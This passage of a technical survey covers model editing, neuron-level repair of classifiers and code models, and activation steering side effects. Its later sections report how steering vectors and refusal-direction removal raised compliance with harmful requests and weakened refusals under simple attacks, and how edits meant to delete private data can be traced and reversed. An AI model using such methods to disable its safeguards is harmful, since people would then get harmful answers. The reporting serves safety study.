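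Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that no method can avoid the problem by fitting the edited sentence better. Infinitely many models assign that sentence the right probability but differ on everything else, just as many different program patches can pass the same test suite. The details of the editing method determine which of these models it produces. They found that MEMIT and most related methods search for the new value in very large steps. When they cut the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 and changed nothing else, plain MEMIT beat the version with Learn the Inference on every measure in their comparison.

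Ye and colleagues also found that edits carry over to consequences much better in ordinary chat. Most earlier tests had asked a model to complete a sentence with the final answer. Ye and colleagues instead put multi-hop questions to edited chat models as a user would, and another language model graded the replies out of 100 for agreement with the new fact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 after ROME edits and 6.4 without them. Most of the edited model's replies got either full marks (56.7%) or zero (24.2%). In 81.3% of its correct replies, the model worked through the steps in order. Once it has written an edited fact, such as that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft, it can use that sentence like any other text in the conversation.

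However, the edits still damaged other facts about the subject. In three of the models, after MEMIT edits, the inserted answer was more probable than the correct one on 70% to 75% of other questions about the edited subject. Ye and colleagues measured this with sentence completion, so a chat user might see fewer such errors.

### Damage that builds up over many edits

In 2024 several groups tested how repeated edits affect a model's general abilities. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, edited three models and tested them on eight tasks, including arithmetic, summarisation and sentiment analysis. Scores fell unevenly as ROME edits accumulated. A single edit with another method, which changes selected neurons, reduced the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks.

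*Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), found that most methods preserved Llama-2-7B's general scores for fewer than 20 edits, although PMET preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 sequential edits, the tested models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Larger models lost ability more slowly under ROME. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), GPT-J received MEMIT edits one at a time, and its score on neighbouring facts declined continuously. It also lost some of the earlier edits, but only a little over a third as many as with ROME.

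Small overlaps add up, as they did for Pike Place Market, but the size of the updates also matters. Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to edits that change the original weights too much. The sum of 100 equal-sized updates is ten times as large as a single update if they are all perpendicular to each other, and 100 times as large if they all point the same way. A matrix enlarged this way adds longer vectors to the residual stream, so later layers receive inputs unlike any in training.

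The large search steps make this worse. Ye and colleagues found that they produce extremely long vectors, which remain well outside the model's normal range even after the editing software shortens them. The efficacy score doesn't reflect this, because the edit succeeds either way. Smaller steps brought the vectors back into the normal range.

### Keeping the update away from other facts

Gu and colleagues reduced the side effects by trimming each update. They kept only the entries that changed the weights most, relative to the weights' original values, and set the rest to zero. The trimmed updates preserved over 94% of the editing performance.

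*AlphaEdit* (2024) instead restricts the direction of the update. It collects the keys of facts to preserve in a matrix K₀ and projects the update onto the *null space* of K₀, the directions that none of those keys use. The projected update Δ′ satisfies Δ′K₀ = 0, so

(W + Δ′)K₀ = WK₀,

and every preserved key returns exactly the value it returned before. In the earlier example, let the Space Needle's key be (1, 0) and the market's (0.1, 0.995). ROME's update responds to the direction (1, 0), which the market's key partly shares. AlphaEdit's would respond to (0.995, −0.1), which is perpendicular to the market's key. With the update scaled up by about 0.5%, the Space Needle still gets its full change and the market gets none. If the two keys had been almost parallel, very little of the direction would have survived the projection, and the edit would have needed a much larger update.

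The guarantee covers only the keys in K₀, which come from a fixed sample of text. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) tested how far it extends and confirmed the original efficacy, paraphrase and specificity scores after 2,000 edits. On Llama3-8B, efficacy was 99.3%, but the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, which means many facts outside the sample had changed. On Qwen2.5-3B, that score fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%.

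The protection weakened beyond the original range of 3,000 edits. After 5,000, Llama3-8B's efficacy was 49.0%, about what guessing between the old and the new answer would give. By 10,000, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1. GPT-J's efficacy also dropped, to 48.3% at 5,000 edits, but was back at 97.8% at 10,000, and Suresh and Hariharan could not explain why. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores matched the original paper's. They could not establish whether the edits or a fault in the published software caused this.

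The text used to decide what to preserve can strongly affect whether a model keeps its other abilities. *Moir* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit left the abilities of Llama3 and OLMo2 stable through thousands of edits. On Qwen3, however, scores on GSM8K (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming) fell to near zero when the key statistics came from Wikipedia text. The scores stayed near their original level when Moir's own method gathered the statistics. Wikipedia contains little arithmetic or code, which may be why statistics from it did not protect those abilities. Refinements of AlphaEdit may also allow more edits before performance collapses. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that on a LLaMA3 model, AlphaEdit scored zero on every measure in three of six settings, while the modified method, BetaEdit, did not collapse in any.

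Adapters leave the original weights unchanged. Two such methods, GRACE and WISE, store edits in an added module and use it only for prompts that seem to match. GRACE applies an edit when a new prompt's activations are close enough to those it has stored. Unrelated prompts run through the original model. But the match depends heavily on wording, a weakness called *lexical bias*, so a user who rephrases a question may get the old answer.

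### What a user would see

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this weakness and the performance of ROME, MEMIT and other methods in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They took 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited each model only on those it had answered wrongly. GRACE succeeded on 99.8% of a sample of the edited questions put to Llama-3-8B. When the researchers placed task instructions before each question, GRACE's success rate fell to 41.2%, while ROME's fell from 98.5% to 93.0%.

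Even those figures were too high, because they came from the field's usual scoring. Under *teacher forcing*, the tester feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer at each step, so an early mistake cannot spoil the rest. The tester also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. Yang and colleagues instead let the models write until they stopped on their own and had another language model judge the result. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods for single edits had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Their individual rates ranged from 1.2% for GRACE to 58.5% for ROME and 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning.

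Cutting answers off early had hidden many of the errors. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, 78.3% of freely written answers were right when the testers cut them to the expected length, but only 55.6% were right when the length was left to the model. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model gave the right name and then kept repeating it. The usual tests missed such faults because they did not check the part of the output where the faults appeared, just as the libtiff scripts did not check the output image.

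The researchers then applied 1,000 edits one after another to each of three models. With ROME and MEMIT, the models ended up answering at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. GRACE left the answers to unrelated questions intact but got no more than 2.2% of the edited ones right, which makes it an extreme case of a narrow patch. Fine-tuning kept an average of 40.5% of the edited answers but scored between 0.4% and 20.4% on unrelated questions. MEMIT did better when it received all 1,000 facts in one batch, though still below 30%. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so these results do not show how it would do under the stricter scoring.

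### Whether the old fact is still there

An edit may change a model's answer without removing the old one. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They trained a *mask*, a list of positions in an edited weight matrix to set to zero, to make the model return to its original answers. Each mask had to work for many different edits. They trained the mask for ROME on 3,000 edits and tested it on 1,700 others.

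The experiments covered ROME and MEMIT edits to three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Depending on the method and model, masks that removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of a layer's weights reversed 82% to 90% of the training edits and 68% to 82% of the test edits. An edit counted as reversed if the old answer once again became more probable than the new one. By a stricter measure, the model's top prediction matched the unedited model's in 60% to 78% of the test cases.

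The result on test edits matters most because the researchers had not trained the mask on those facts. The mask could not have learned the old answers in training, so they must have survived in the edited model. However, the test facts involved the same ten kinds of relation as the training facts, such as a person's field of work, so the mask might do less well on other kinds.

Holmov and colleagues propose that an edit works by overpowering the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, the layer that ROME had edited pushed towards the new answer about 35 times as strongly as it had towards the old one. Attention in later layers then gave this signal far more weight than usual, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed the excess attention. When it was kept in place during new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so most edits depended on the masked weights, though some succeeded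 without them.

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. It worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where their tracing had found the strongest effects. Tracing therefore helped identify a good region to edit, but they also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact. If so, an editor does not need to find where a particular fact is stored. The mask results further weaken the case for locating a fact first, since the old answers survived a successful edit. An edit can succeed where it can override the old answer, whether or not the model stores the fact there.

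When an edit corrects a chief executive's name, a suppressed old answer may be harmless as long as it stays suppressed. It matters more when the edit is meant to delete something, such as a private address. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of ROME's updates can reveal which layer they changed. Anyone with the model's weights might then find the edit and recover what it was meant to remove.

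## Patching single neurons in image classifiers and code-writing models

Many faults involve more than a single wrong fact. An image classifier may mistake cats for dogs, and a code-writing model may keep using a function that no longer exists. Software engineers borrowed the steps of program repair to correct such faults: find the part that causes the failure, change it, and check for damage. They began with image classifiers, where every test image has one right label, so repaired and broken cases are easy to count.

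### Repairing cats and breaking dogs

Arachne, which Sohn, Kang and Yoo introduced in 2019, searches over weights much as GenProg searches over lines of code. It picks the last-layer weights that most influence the network's errors on a set of misclassified images. It then tries many new values for those weights, scoring each attempt by how many of these images it corrects and how many correctly classified images, from a random sample, the network still classifies correctly. But because Arachne picks the weights using only misclassified images, it can pick ones that the network needs to classify many other images correctly.

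Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this in *NeuRecover* by using the network's training history. Their tool compares the finished network with a copy saved before the last pass through the training data. It picks weights that changed a lot between the two and strongly affect images that only the earlier copy classified correctly. It leaves out weights that strongly affect images that only the finished network classifies correctly.

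One test targeted a network that mistook cats for dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network classified 8,088 of 10,000 test images correctly, and about 339 of the images it got wrong were cats. The approximate counts below are calculated from the average rates that Tokui and colleagues report.

| Method | Cats repaired (of 339) | All errors repaired (of 1,912) | Correct images broken (of 8,088) |
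|---|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 113 | 202 | 301 |
| NeuRecover | 16 | 73 | 40 |
| Retraining | 59 | 523 | 400 |

Arachne corrected a third of the misclassified cat images but caused large regressions on dog images, which would be expected if the patch had mainly made the network more likely to output "cat". NeuRecover caused far fewer regressions but also corrected few cat images. Retraining gave the best overall accuracy but caused the most regressions. Within a single class, it often corrected many images while causing errors on others, which Tokui and colleagues call a shuffling effect. An engineer who had already reviewed the old network's errors for safety would have 400 new ones to review.

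NeuRecover could also do net harm. When used on a weaker network to fix errors of every kind, it repaired about 365 images and broke about 507. Arachne repaired about 778 and broke about 2,205.

NeuRecover's improvement over Arachne came more from how it scores attempted patches than from using the training history to choose which weights to change. It scores them by the shares of images repaired and kept intact, whereas Arachne uses the raw numbers. When Tokui and colleagues restored Arachne's scoring formula, the share of correctly classified images that the patches broke in the CIFAR-10 network rose from 4.1% to 18.7%. When they instead stopped protecting the weights behind improved images, it rose only to 6.1%. They had to rebuild Arachne from its published description, so the original tool might perform differently.

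### A repair that broke nothing

A team at Fujitsu later reported a repair with no regressions in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2023). They worked with a classifier for car photographs and a dataset of 10,186 images. They used a simplified version of NeuRecover because nobody had kept the training history. They tried 66 settings and ran each ten times. Under some settings, a repair attempt scored zero if it made the model misclassify even one of the sampled images it had previously classified correctly.

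For photographs of the front or back of a car, Nakagawa and colleagues found a repair that broke no test images. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling, but the repairs still broke some individual images. Avoiding every regression left very few repairs, sometimes one or none, and some of the "repaired" networks had almost the same weights as before. After 660 runs, a clean result on the test images could also be partly due to luck. They stress that they cannot guarantee that a repair will cause no regressions on new data.

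Using more control images did not always help. Regressions increased when the sample of correct images doubled from 500 to 1,000. The score depended on the share of sampled images that stayed correct, so each broken image now lowered the score by half as much.

*Provable repair* methods write the desired behaviour as mathematical constraints and solve for weights that satisfy them. One of them, PRDNN, restructures the network so that the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The guarantee covers only the inputs named in the constraints, which may be a list of examples or a whole region of possible inputs. The patched network can still regress on other inputs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* that such methods often scale poorly to larger networks and may work only with certain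 activation functions.

### Replacing a wrong token in a code model

*Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) presents MINT (originally MENT), a tool for repairing code models. It is based on the idea that a model's failure can be described by two tokens, the one the model ranks first and the one it should have written.

1. It ranks MLP neurons by how much they contribute to the wrong token, multiplying each neuron's activation by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to that neuron.
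2. It computes a direction d from the wrong token to the desired one, d = normalised(s_desired − s_wrong). Here s is the vector that the model's last step reads as that token.
3. For each of the ten top-ranked neurons, it tries mixing d into r, the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream: r′ = (r + αd) / (1 + α). It uses the smallest α that makes the desired token as probable as possible.
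4. It patches the neuron that best closes the gap between the two tokens' probabilities. If the desired token is still not ranked first, it patches another. After five neurons without success, it restores the original weights.

Patching one neuron was usually enough to correct a mistake. In one case, a model used `distance.manhattan()` to compute a Manhattan distance, but SciPy has no such function. After MINT changed the answer to `distance.cityblock()`, the model also used `cityblock()` in a reworded question and in a problem about a forklift. It still used `chebyshev()` for Chebyshev distances.

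To measure such effects more widely, Gu and colleagues built a benchmark of 450 short code prompts in 15 groups. After each repair, they tested nine related prompts, which needed the same replacement, and 14 unrelated ones from other groups. They measured *generalisation* on the related prompts and specificity, as with fact edits, on the unrelated ones. On average, a repair to StarCoder2-3B raised accuracy on related prompts by 47.6 percentage points and changed it on unrelated prompts by 5.8. For CodeLlama-7B, the figures were 27.3 and 5.3.

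In this benchmark, though, "related" means only that the prompts share a pair of tokens. In one group, the wrong token is always `=`, and the desired token is `+`, `~` or `%`, depending on the variant. The right choice in real code depends on what the programmer wants, so a high score shows that a patch can redirect a token but doesn't show that the model understands its mistake. Patches to randomly chosen neurons also fixed the target token consistently, but they had almost no effect on the related prompts.

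The same team's later method, STAR, can change many neurons and repair several tokens together. It computes the size of each weight change from the two tokens, takes the direction from the gradient, and repeats this up to ten times. Gu and colleagues compared it with MINT and ordinary gradient descent on the same benchmark. Each cell gives generalisation, then specificity, and the best score for each is 1.

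| Model | MINT | STAR | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.007 / 0.993 | 0.925 / 0.114 | 0.988 / 0.039 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.000 / 1.000 | 0.929 / 0.683 | 0.959 / 0.336 |
| OpenCoder-8B | 0.001 / 1.000 | 0.378 / 0.891 | 0.904 / 0.525 |

In the new experiments, MINT's repairs barely generalised to related prompts, unlike in the earlier results, possibly because these experiments limited how much any method could change a weight. STAR generalised much better, but on CodeLlama-7B it disturbed unrelated prompts nearly as much as gradient descent did.

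One failure suggests that these patches make a word more likely even in places where it does not belong. StarCoder2-7B had to write a command that submits a job to several computers, or nodes. It wrote "script" in a file name where it should have written "job". STAR, which repairs one token at a time, corrected the file name, but the model then also wrote "job" earlier in the command, where it had correctly written "nodes" before the patch.

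### Whether blame finds the neurons to patch

MINT and STAR both assume that the neurons most responsible for a failure are good ones to change. Gu, Zhang and colleagues tested that assumption in *Mind the Gaps* (October 2026) on faults caused by changes to software libraries. For example, a newer version of Python no longer accepts the `loop` setting in the function `wait_for`, but a model trained on older code keeps including it.

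For each failure, they calculated a patch that could change any neuron in the selected layers, and listed the neurons that contributed most to it. They compared this with an equally long list of the most blamed neurons. Of all the neurons on the two lists combined, an average of only 15% to 20% appeared on both, and never more than 29% in 1,332 cases. For two unrelated lists, the figure would have been about 2%. Blame is therefore informative but a poor way to pick the best neurons. It favours neurons whose output already pushes strongly for or against the wrong token, whereas a patch can give a neuron a new output and only needs the neuron to be active when the failure occurs.

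They then changed only how they ranked the neurons, keeping the patching formula and the number of neurons the same. OpenCoder-8B passed 25.0% of the Python tasks after repairs that used a gradient-based ranking like MINT's, and 61.1% after repairs that ranked neurons by their direct effect on the two tokens. On another model, OxCoder-9B, the choice of ranking made no significant difference, probably because many different sets of neurons can carry the same repair.

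Correcting all the wrong tokens together mattered more. The new method, ASTRA, solves a single set of equations that covers every failing token in an answer. When Gu and colleagues made it correct the tokens one after another, its success rate fell by 34.2 percentage points, because each correction disturbed earlier ones that used the same neurons. With the joint solution, the models passed 66.7% of tasks on average, compared with 48.4% with STAR and 20.1% without repair. They did even better when the test used a new wording.

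These target tests are stronger than MINT's because they run the finished program. However, each repair used a reference solution to a programming task, and the test then posed the same task in different words. A patched model could pass by reproducing that solution, so the tests do not show whether it would use the new version of the function in a different program.

The control tests were even weaker. After each of 132 separate repairs to general programming problems, the researchers checked 32 other problems by comparing the model's tokens with a reference answer under teacher forcing, without running the resulting programs. Similarity to the reference fell by 0.1% and 2.0% on the two larger models and by 4.1% on the smallest. A single wrong token can break a program while hardly changing its similarity score, so these figures don't show how many working programs the repairs broke. Gu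 and colleagues conclude that a regression check is still necessary before accepting a patch.

### Testing for a whole class of errors

A better test of generalisation would group failures by the mistake behind them. *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Xue, Bolik and colleagues, 2026) presents KECode, a benchmark that does this for translation from Java to the programming language D. It has 600 samples with unit tests and sorts the errors into clusters. One typical error is storing the length of a text, which D treats as a large unsigned number, in an ordinary integer without converting it. The benchmark measures how many of the target errors an edit corrects, how the target cluster changes, and how errors in other clusters change. It would therefore reveal an edit that fixes the conversion error but causes more errors of another kind.

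Kolpona, from November 2026, goes further and makes such a check a condition for keeping an edit. Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Kolpona*, set out to improve models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They used *weight-space programming*, in which a general-purpose language model reads and rewrites another network's weights directly, without gradient training. Claude proposed the edits under the researchers' supervision, and each edit was usually one or two neurons with this output:

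output = u · silu(g·x) · (p·x)

Here x is the neuron's input. The function silu is close to zero when g·x is very negative, so g keeps the neuron nearly inactive except where a particular habit begins. The vector p measures something the model has already computed, such as the type of reset a specification requires. The vector u raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens, and Farazi and colleagues calculate it so that the scores of a list of protected tokens stay the same.

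They then ran the original and the edited model on fresh practice tasks, with the same random seeds. They kept an edit if it met three conditions:

- the failure class it targeted disappeared
- no new failure class appeared
- the edited model gained more tasks than it lost.

The third condition is weak on its own, because an edit that shuffled successes and failures at random would meet it almost half the time. The first runs used only 128 to 512 tasks, so Farazi and colleagues later checked groups of edits on a much larger pool with McNemar's test, which compares the number of tasks gained with the number lost.

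Some losses are likely even when an edit works as intended. If an edit changes the model's answer on a share D of tasks, and among those it rescues a share r and breaks a share s, then

gain in accuracy = D(r − s).

Suppose an edit changes 20 answers in 100. Six wrong answers become correct and two correct answers become wrong, so accuracy rises by four points despite the two regressions. Changing one token can change everything the model writes after it, so some correct answers will become wrong by chance.

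Editing 16 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B raised its success rate on a Verilog benchmark from 31.7% to 55.4%, improving results on 63 tasks and worsening them on nine. The benchmark was not fully held out, because its first results had revealed a fault that the next edits targeted. The Python results are cleaner because the edits were made without using Python tasks. On one Python benchmark, the edited model solved 16 problems that the original had failed and failed five that the original had solved. On another, it gained 49 and lost 12.

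This is the best evidence here that neuron patches can repair a class of errors and not just a list of tokens. Many of the original failures happened because the model reasoned in circles until it ran out of space, a problem that does not depend on the programming language. But Kolpona could repair only classes of errors that began at a recognisable point and depended on a few tokens. Mistakes in the logic of a design remained. Successful edits often reduced a class of errors without removing it. One cut the number of answers with the wrong type of reset from 52 to 21 out of 128, which does not strictly meet the first condition.

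An edit to the larger Qwen3.8-27B, which made the model more likely to start by calling a tool, did not clearly meet the third criterion. The model solved 171 of 200 practice tasks both before and after the edit, but it solved seven it had previously failed and failed seven it had previously solved. The researchers kept the edit.

All of these tests involved code, so they could not reveal damage outside coding. One edit to Qwen3.5-4B, meant to stop the circular reasoning, lowers the score of the word "Wait" by about 6 at every position in every text, which cuts the word's odds by a factor of about 400 at standard settings. Reasoning models often write "Wait" just before they correct themselves. The edit improved the coding results, but a model that rarely stops to reconsider might do worse on other kinds of question, and none of Kolpona's three conditions would detect that.

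## Steering one trait and changing others

Developers also want to change broader traits, such as how brief, cautious or friendly a model is. These traits rarely depend on a wrong token or a few neurons, so researchers often use activation steering instead. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) lists 16 style features that each appear in at least five research papers, including "concise", "friendly" and "expert". The paper found that making a model more concise can also make it seem less expert, according to a summary in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026). Testing a steering vector only for conciseness could therefore miss that it makes the answers worse.

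### How to build a steering vector

An engineer who wants a more concise model starts with pairs of contrasting examples. Ong and colleagues used about 50 pairs for each behaviour. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one called for the behaviour and the other discouraged it. They recorded the model's activations h at one layer, at the last token of each prompt, and averaged the differences:

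v = average of [h(behaviour expressed) − h(behaviour suppressed)]

In a common variant called contrastive activation addition, each pair is the same multiple-choice question filled in with two different answers, and the engineer records the activations at the answer letter.

Averaging cancels whatever varies at random between the pairs, but anything that differs consistently stays in the vector. If all the concise examples also leave out explanations, the vector will encode both brevity and a lack of explanation.

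When Ong and colleagues added the vector to the running model, they scaled it to the size of the activations at the chosen layer:

h′ = h + αnv

Here v has length one, n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength. At α = 0.05, the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation.

A vector may work at some layers and not at others. Ong and colleagues tested which layers gave reliable control and chose one near the middle of each model, such as layer 13 of 28. The choice of layer can also affect what else the vector changes. For example, the directions for true and false agreement separated only in later layers.

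A steering vector has no effect if its strength, α, is too low, and it makes the text incoherent if α is too high. For each vector, Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of α in which the output stayed fluent and did not repeat itself. The limits ran from ±0.008 to ±0.06 on one model and from ±0.3 to ±0.8 on another, so a strength that is safe for one model can make another's output incoherent.

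### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues then measured how steering each behaviour changed all the others. They tested 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, including asking clarifying questions, showing empathy, adding security checks to code and refusing borderline requests. Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen, and only those counted as steerable.

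For each vector, the models answered 96 prompts at five strengths, four times each. The prompts ranged from vague requests ("Book me a flight") to angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions. Another language model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for each pair of behaviours and defined the effect as

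effect of steering i on behaviour j = slope of j's score against α × width of i's range of α.

The results form a *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Filling it took about 128,000 answers per model.

After correction for multiple comparisons, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, depending on the model, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour on average. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, and a few were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering the model to give clear explanations of its policies raised its initiative score by 1.09 points. Steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours on that model, while steering for detecting harmful intent changed nine.

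Some of these changes are expected effects of the steering, not regressions. For example, the matrix includes the drop in examples when a model is steered towards minimal answers. The matrix also misses small effects, since the smallest effect it could typically detect was about 0.1 points.

Vectors pointing in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This control was small, with six conditions and one random seed, but the matrix also stayed similar when the researchers rebuilt it from two separate halves of the prompts (the correlations were 0.73 to 0.86). The judge's scores are less well supported. A second language model largely agreed with them, but when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the agreement met the team's standard for only four behaviours.

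Much of the matrix follows a single pattern. About 64% of its variance fits the form

effect of i on j ≈ aᵢbⱼ,

where aᵢ is how much steering behaviour i makes the model elaborate, and bⱼ is how much behaviour j increases when the model elaborates. Steering for initiative, for example, also brings more examples and more step-by-step teaching, and steering for brevity does the reverse. The pattern is not simply a matter of longer answers, because response length accounted for at most 19% of the variance in the effects. Nor does it cover everything. For nearly half of the significant effects, most of the change came from something else. On the two Gemma models this included most of the change in safety behaviours, so an engineer who checked only whether answers had become longer or shorter would miss it.

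Side effects also depend on which behaviour the engineer steers. On Gemma-3-4B, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

A common shortcut for predicting these side effects is to check whether two steering vectors point in similar directions, measured by cosine similarity. This measure is the same for A and B as for B and A, so it can't predict that steering A increases B while steering B decreases A. In tests on behaviours left out of the fitting, it explained at most 19% of the variance in the effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%.

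### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects from the unsteered model alone. Their method has three steps.

1. They collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, with the judge's scores, and record the activations at the layer where they would add the vector and at another layer four or five further on.
2. They fit a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones. Multiplying a steering vector by W estimates what it will have become by the later layer.
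3. For each behaviour j they fit a *probe* rⱼ, a vector whose dot product with the later activations predicts the judge's score for j.

The forecast for steering behaviour i is then

predicted effect on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ.

Unlike cosine similarity, this measure can depend on which trait is steered. Suppose W changes nothing, the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the probes are (1, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Steering A changes B by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5, while steering B changes A by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5. The cosine similarity between the two steering vectors is zero.

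The researchers tested the method on behaviours whose measured effects they had held back. The strongest tenth of its forecasts correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. But plain cosine similarity scored 66% to 75% on its own strongest tenth, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The new method was better at ranking all of a vector's side effects from most positive to most negative. Its rank correlation with the measurements was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Both are far below the 0.79 to 0.91 that the noise in the measurements would allow. These rankings also leave out the behaviours that the probes could not recognise reliably, about a third to almost half of the 67.

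The method is worse at finding the large effects. Its strongest tenth of forecasts included only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, although it predicted the direction of those correctly at least 90% of the time. An engineer who tested only the flagged behaviours would miss about four in five of the largest side effects. Knowing which behaviours tend to change under any steering predicted the size of effects better, but that requires measurements from earlier steering. The forecasts can therefore help decide which control tests to run first, but they can't justify skipping the others, and they cover only behaviours that someone has listed.

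### Ordinary steering and harmful requests

A steered model may stop refusing harmful requests, a side effect that has received more attention than the rest. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) steered three models for ordinary commercial purposes. One vector, built using only harmless requests as examples, made the models more willing to comply. Another made them answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The researchers then gave the models 400 harmful requests without disguising them. The table gives the largest increase they highlight for each vector.

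| Model and vector | Intended effect | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compliance | Refusals of harmless requests: 2% → 0% | 2% → 38.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, JSON | Valid JSON: 61% → 74% | 0% → 11.5% |

The compliance result is less surprising, since the researchers made that vector by reversing one for refusal. Still, its benefit was too small to justify the harm in Llama-3, which had refused only two in 100 harmless requests before steering. The JSON vector has no obvious connection to safety. But Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' output most in the first few tokens, where a refusal normally starts, and a model that opens with JSON may never get to the refusal. They recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and repeating the safety tests whenever the vector, layer or strength changes.

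Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested nine traits with no stated link to refusal, including openness, sycophancy and a preference for short-term reward. They steered Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, both with plain requests and with two simple, well-known attacks meant to get around refusals.

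With plain requests, steering usually changed the rate of compliance with harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. Under the attacks, the changes ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the rate, while steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it. A lower rate was not always an improvement. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the Qwen models refuse more harmful requests but also sharply increased their refusals of harmless ones.

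Little of this showed up on general benchmarks. Li and colleagues also tested three of the vectors on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Most scores changed by less than five points, and the largest change was a 12.3-point gain on MMLU for Qwen2.5-7B. The four Qwen models' TriviaQA scores changed by less than a tenth of a point, which is odd for vectors that affected refusals so much.

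### The refusal direction

To explain these changes, Li and colleagues used the *refusal direction*, a direction in a model's activations that tracks whether it declines a harmful request. They computed it by a method that Arditi and colleagues had introduced in 2024:

r = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

This gives one candidate for each layer. They kept the candidate whose removal most reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests, provided that adding it made the model refuse harmless requests and removing it barely affected other output.

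They then compared each steering vector's similarity to r with its effect on the attack success rate. Vectors that pointed along r lowered the rate, and vectors that pointed against it raised it. Under one of the two attacks, similarity to r explained at least 85% of the variance in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained only 2%, but it explained 66% with plain requests and 88% under the other attack. Each figure comes from only nine vectors, which fell into two groups, one with positive similarity and one with negative, so a high figure may mostly reflect the difference between the groups.

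A more direct test is to take the refusal part out of a steering vector and see what is left of the effect. With r scaled to length one, the trimmed vector is

v⊥ = v − (v · r)r.

If v is (−3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the trimmed vector is (0, 4), which is perpendicular to r. Li and colleagues trimmed all their vectors this way. The change in attack success, averaged over traits, strengths and attacks, shrank by 11% to 25%, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-14B under one attack, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

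So the overlap with r causes some of the effect, but most of the effect remains when that overlap is removed. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which r is only one, or that later layers may recreate the part they removed. Similarity to r may also correlate with some other property of these nine vectors that causes most of the effect.

### Two studies that disagree

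Ong and colleagues tested the same idea on their own vectors and got a different result. Across the steered behaviours, they correlated each vector's similarity to their refusal vector with its measured effect on how strictly the model refused. If overlap with refusal drove the effect, the correlation should be positive. It was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 on the three models. The upper bounds of the 95% confidence intervals were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.19, which are consistent with a weak positive correlation but not a moderate one.

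The two teams differed in almost every part of the test.

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of harmful requests answered, with and without attacks | Judge's score for strict refusal, averaged over six kinds of prompt |
| Refusal direction | Harmful against harmless requests, selected for its control over refusal | Steering vector from prompts that call for or discourage strict refusal |
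| Vectors compared | 9 traits and attitudes | 46 to 51 assistant behaviours |
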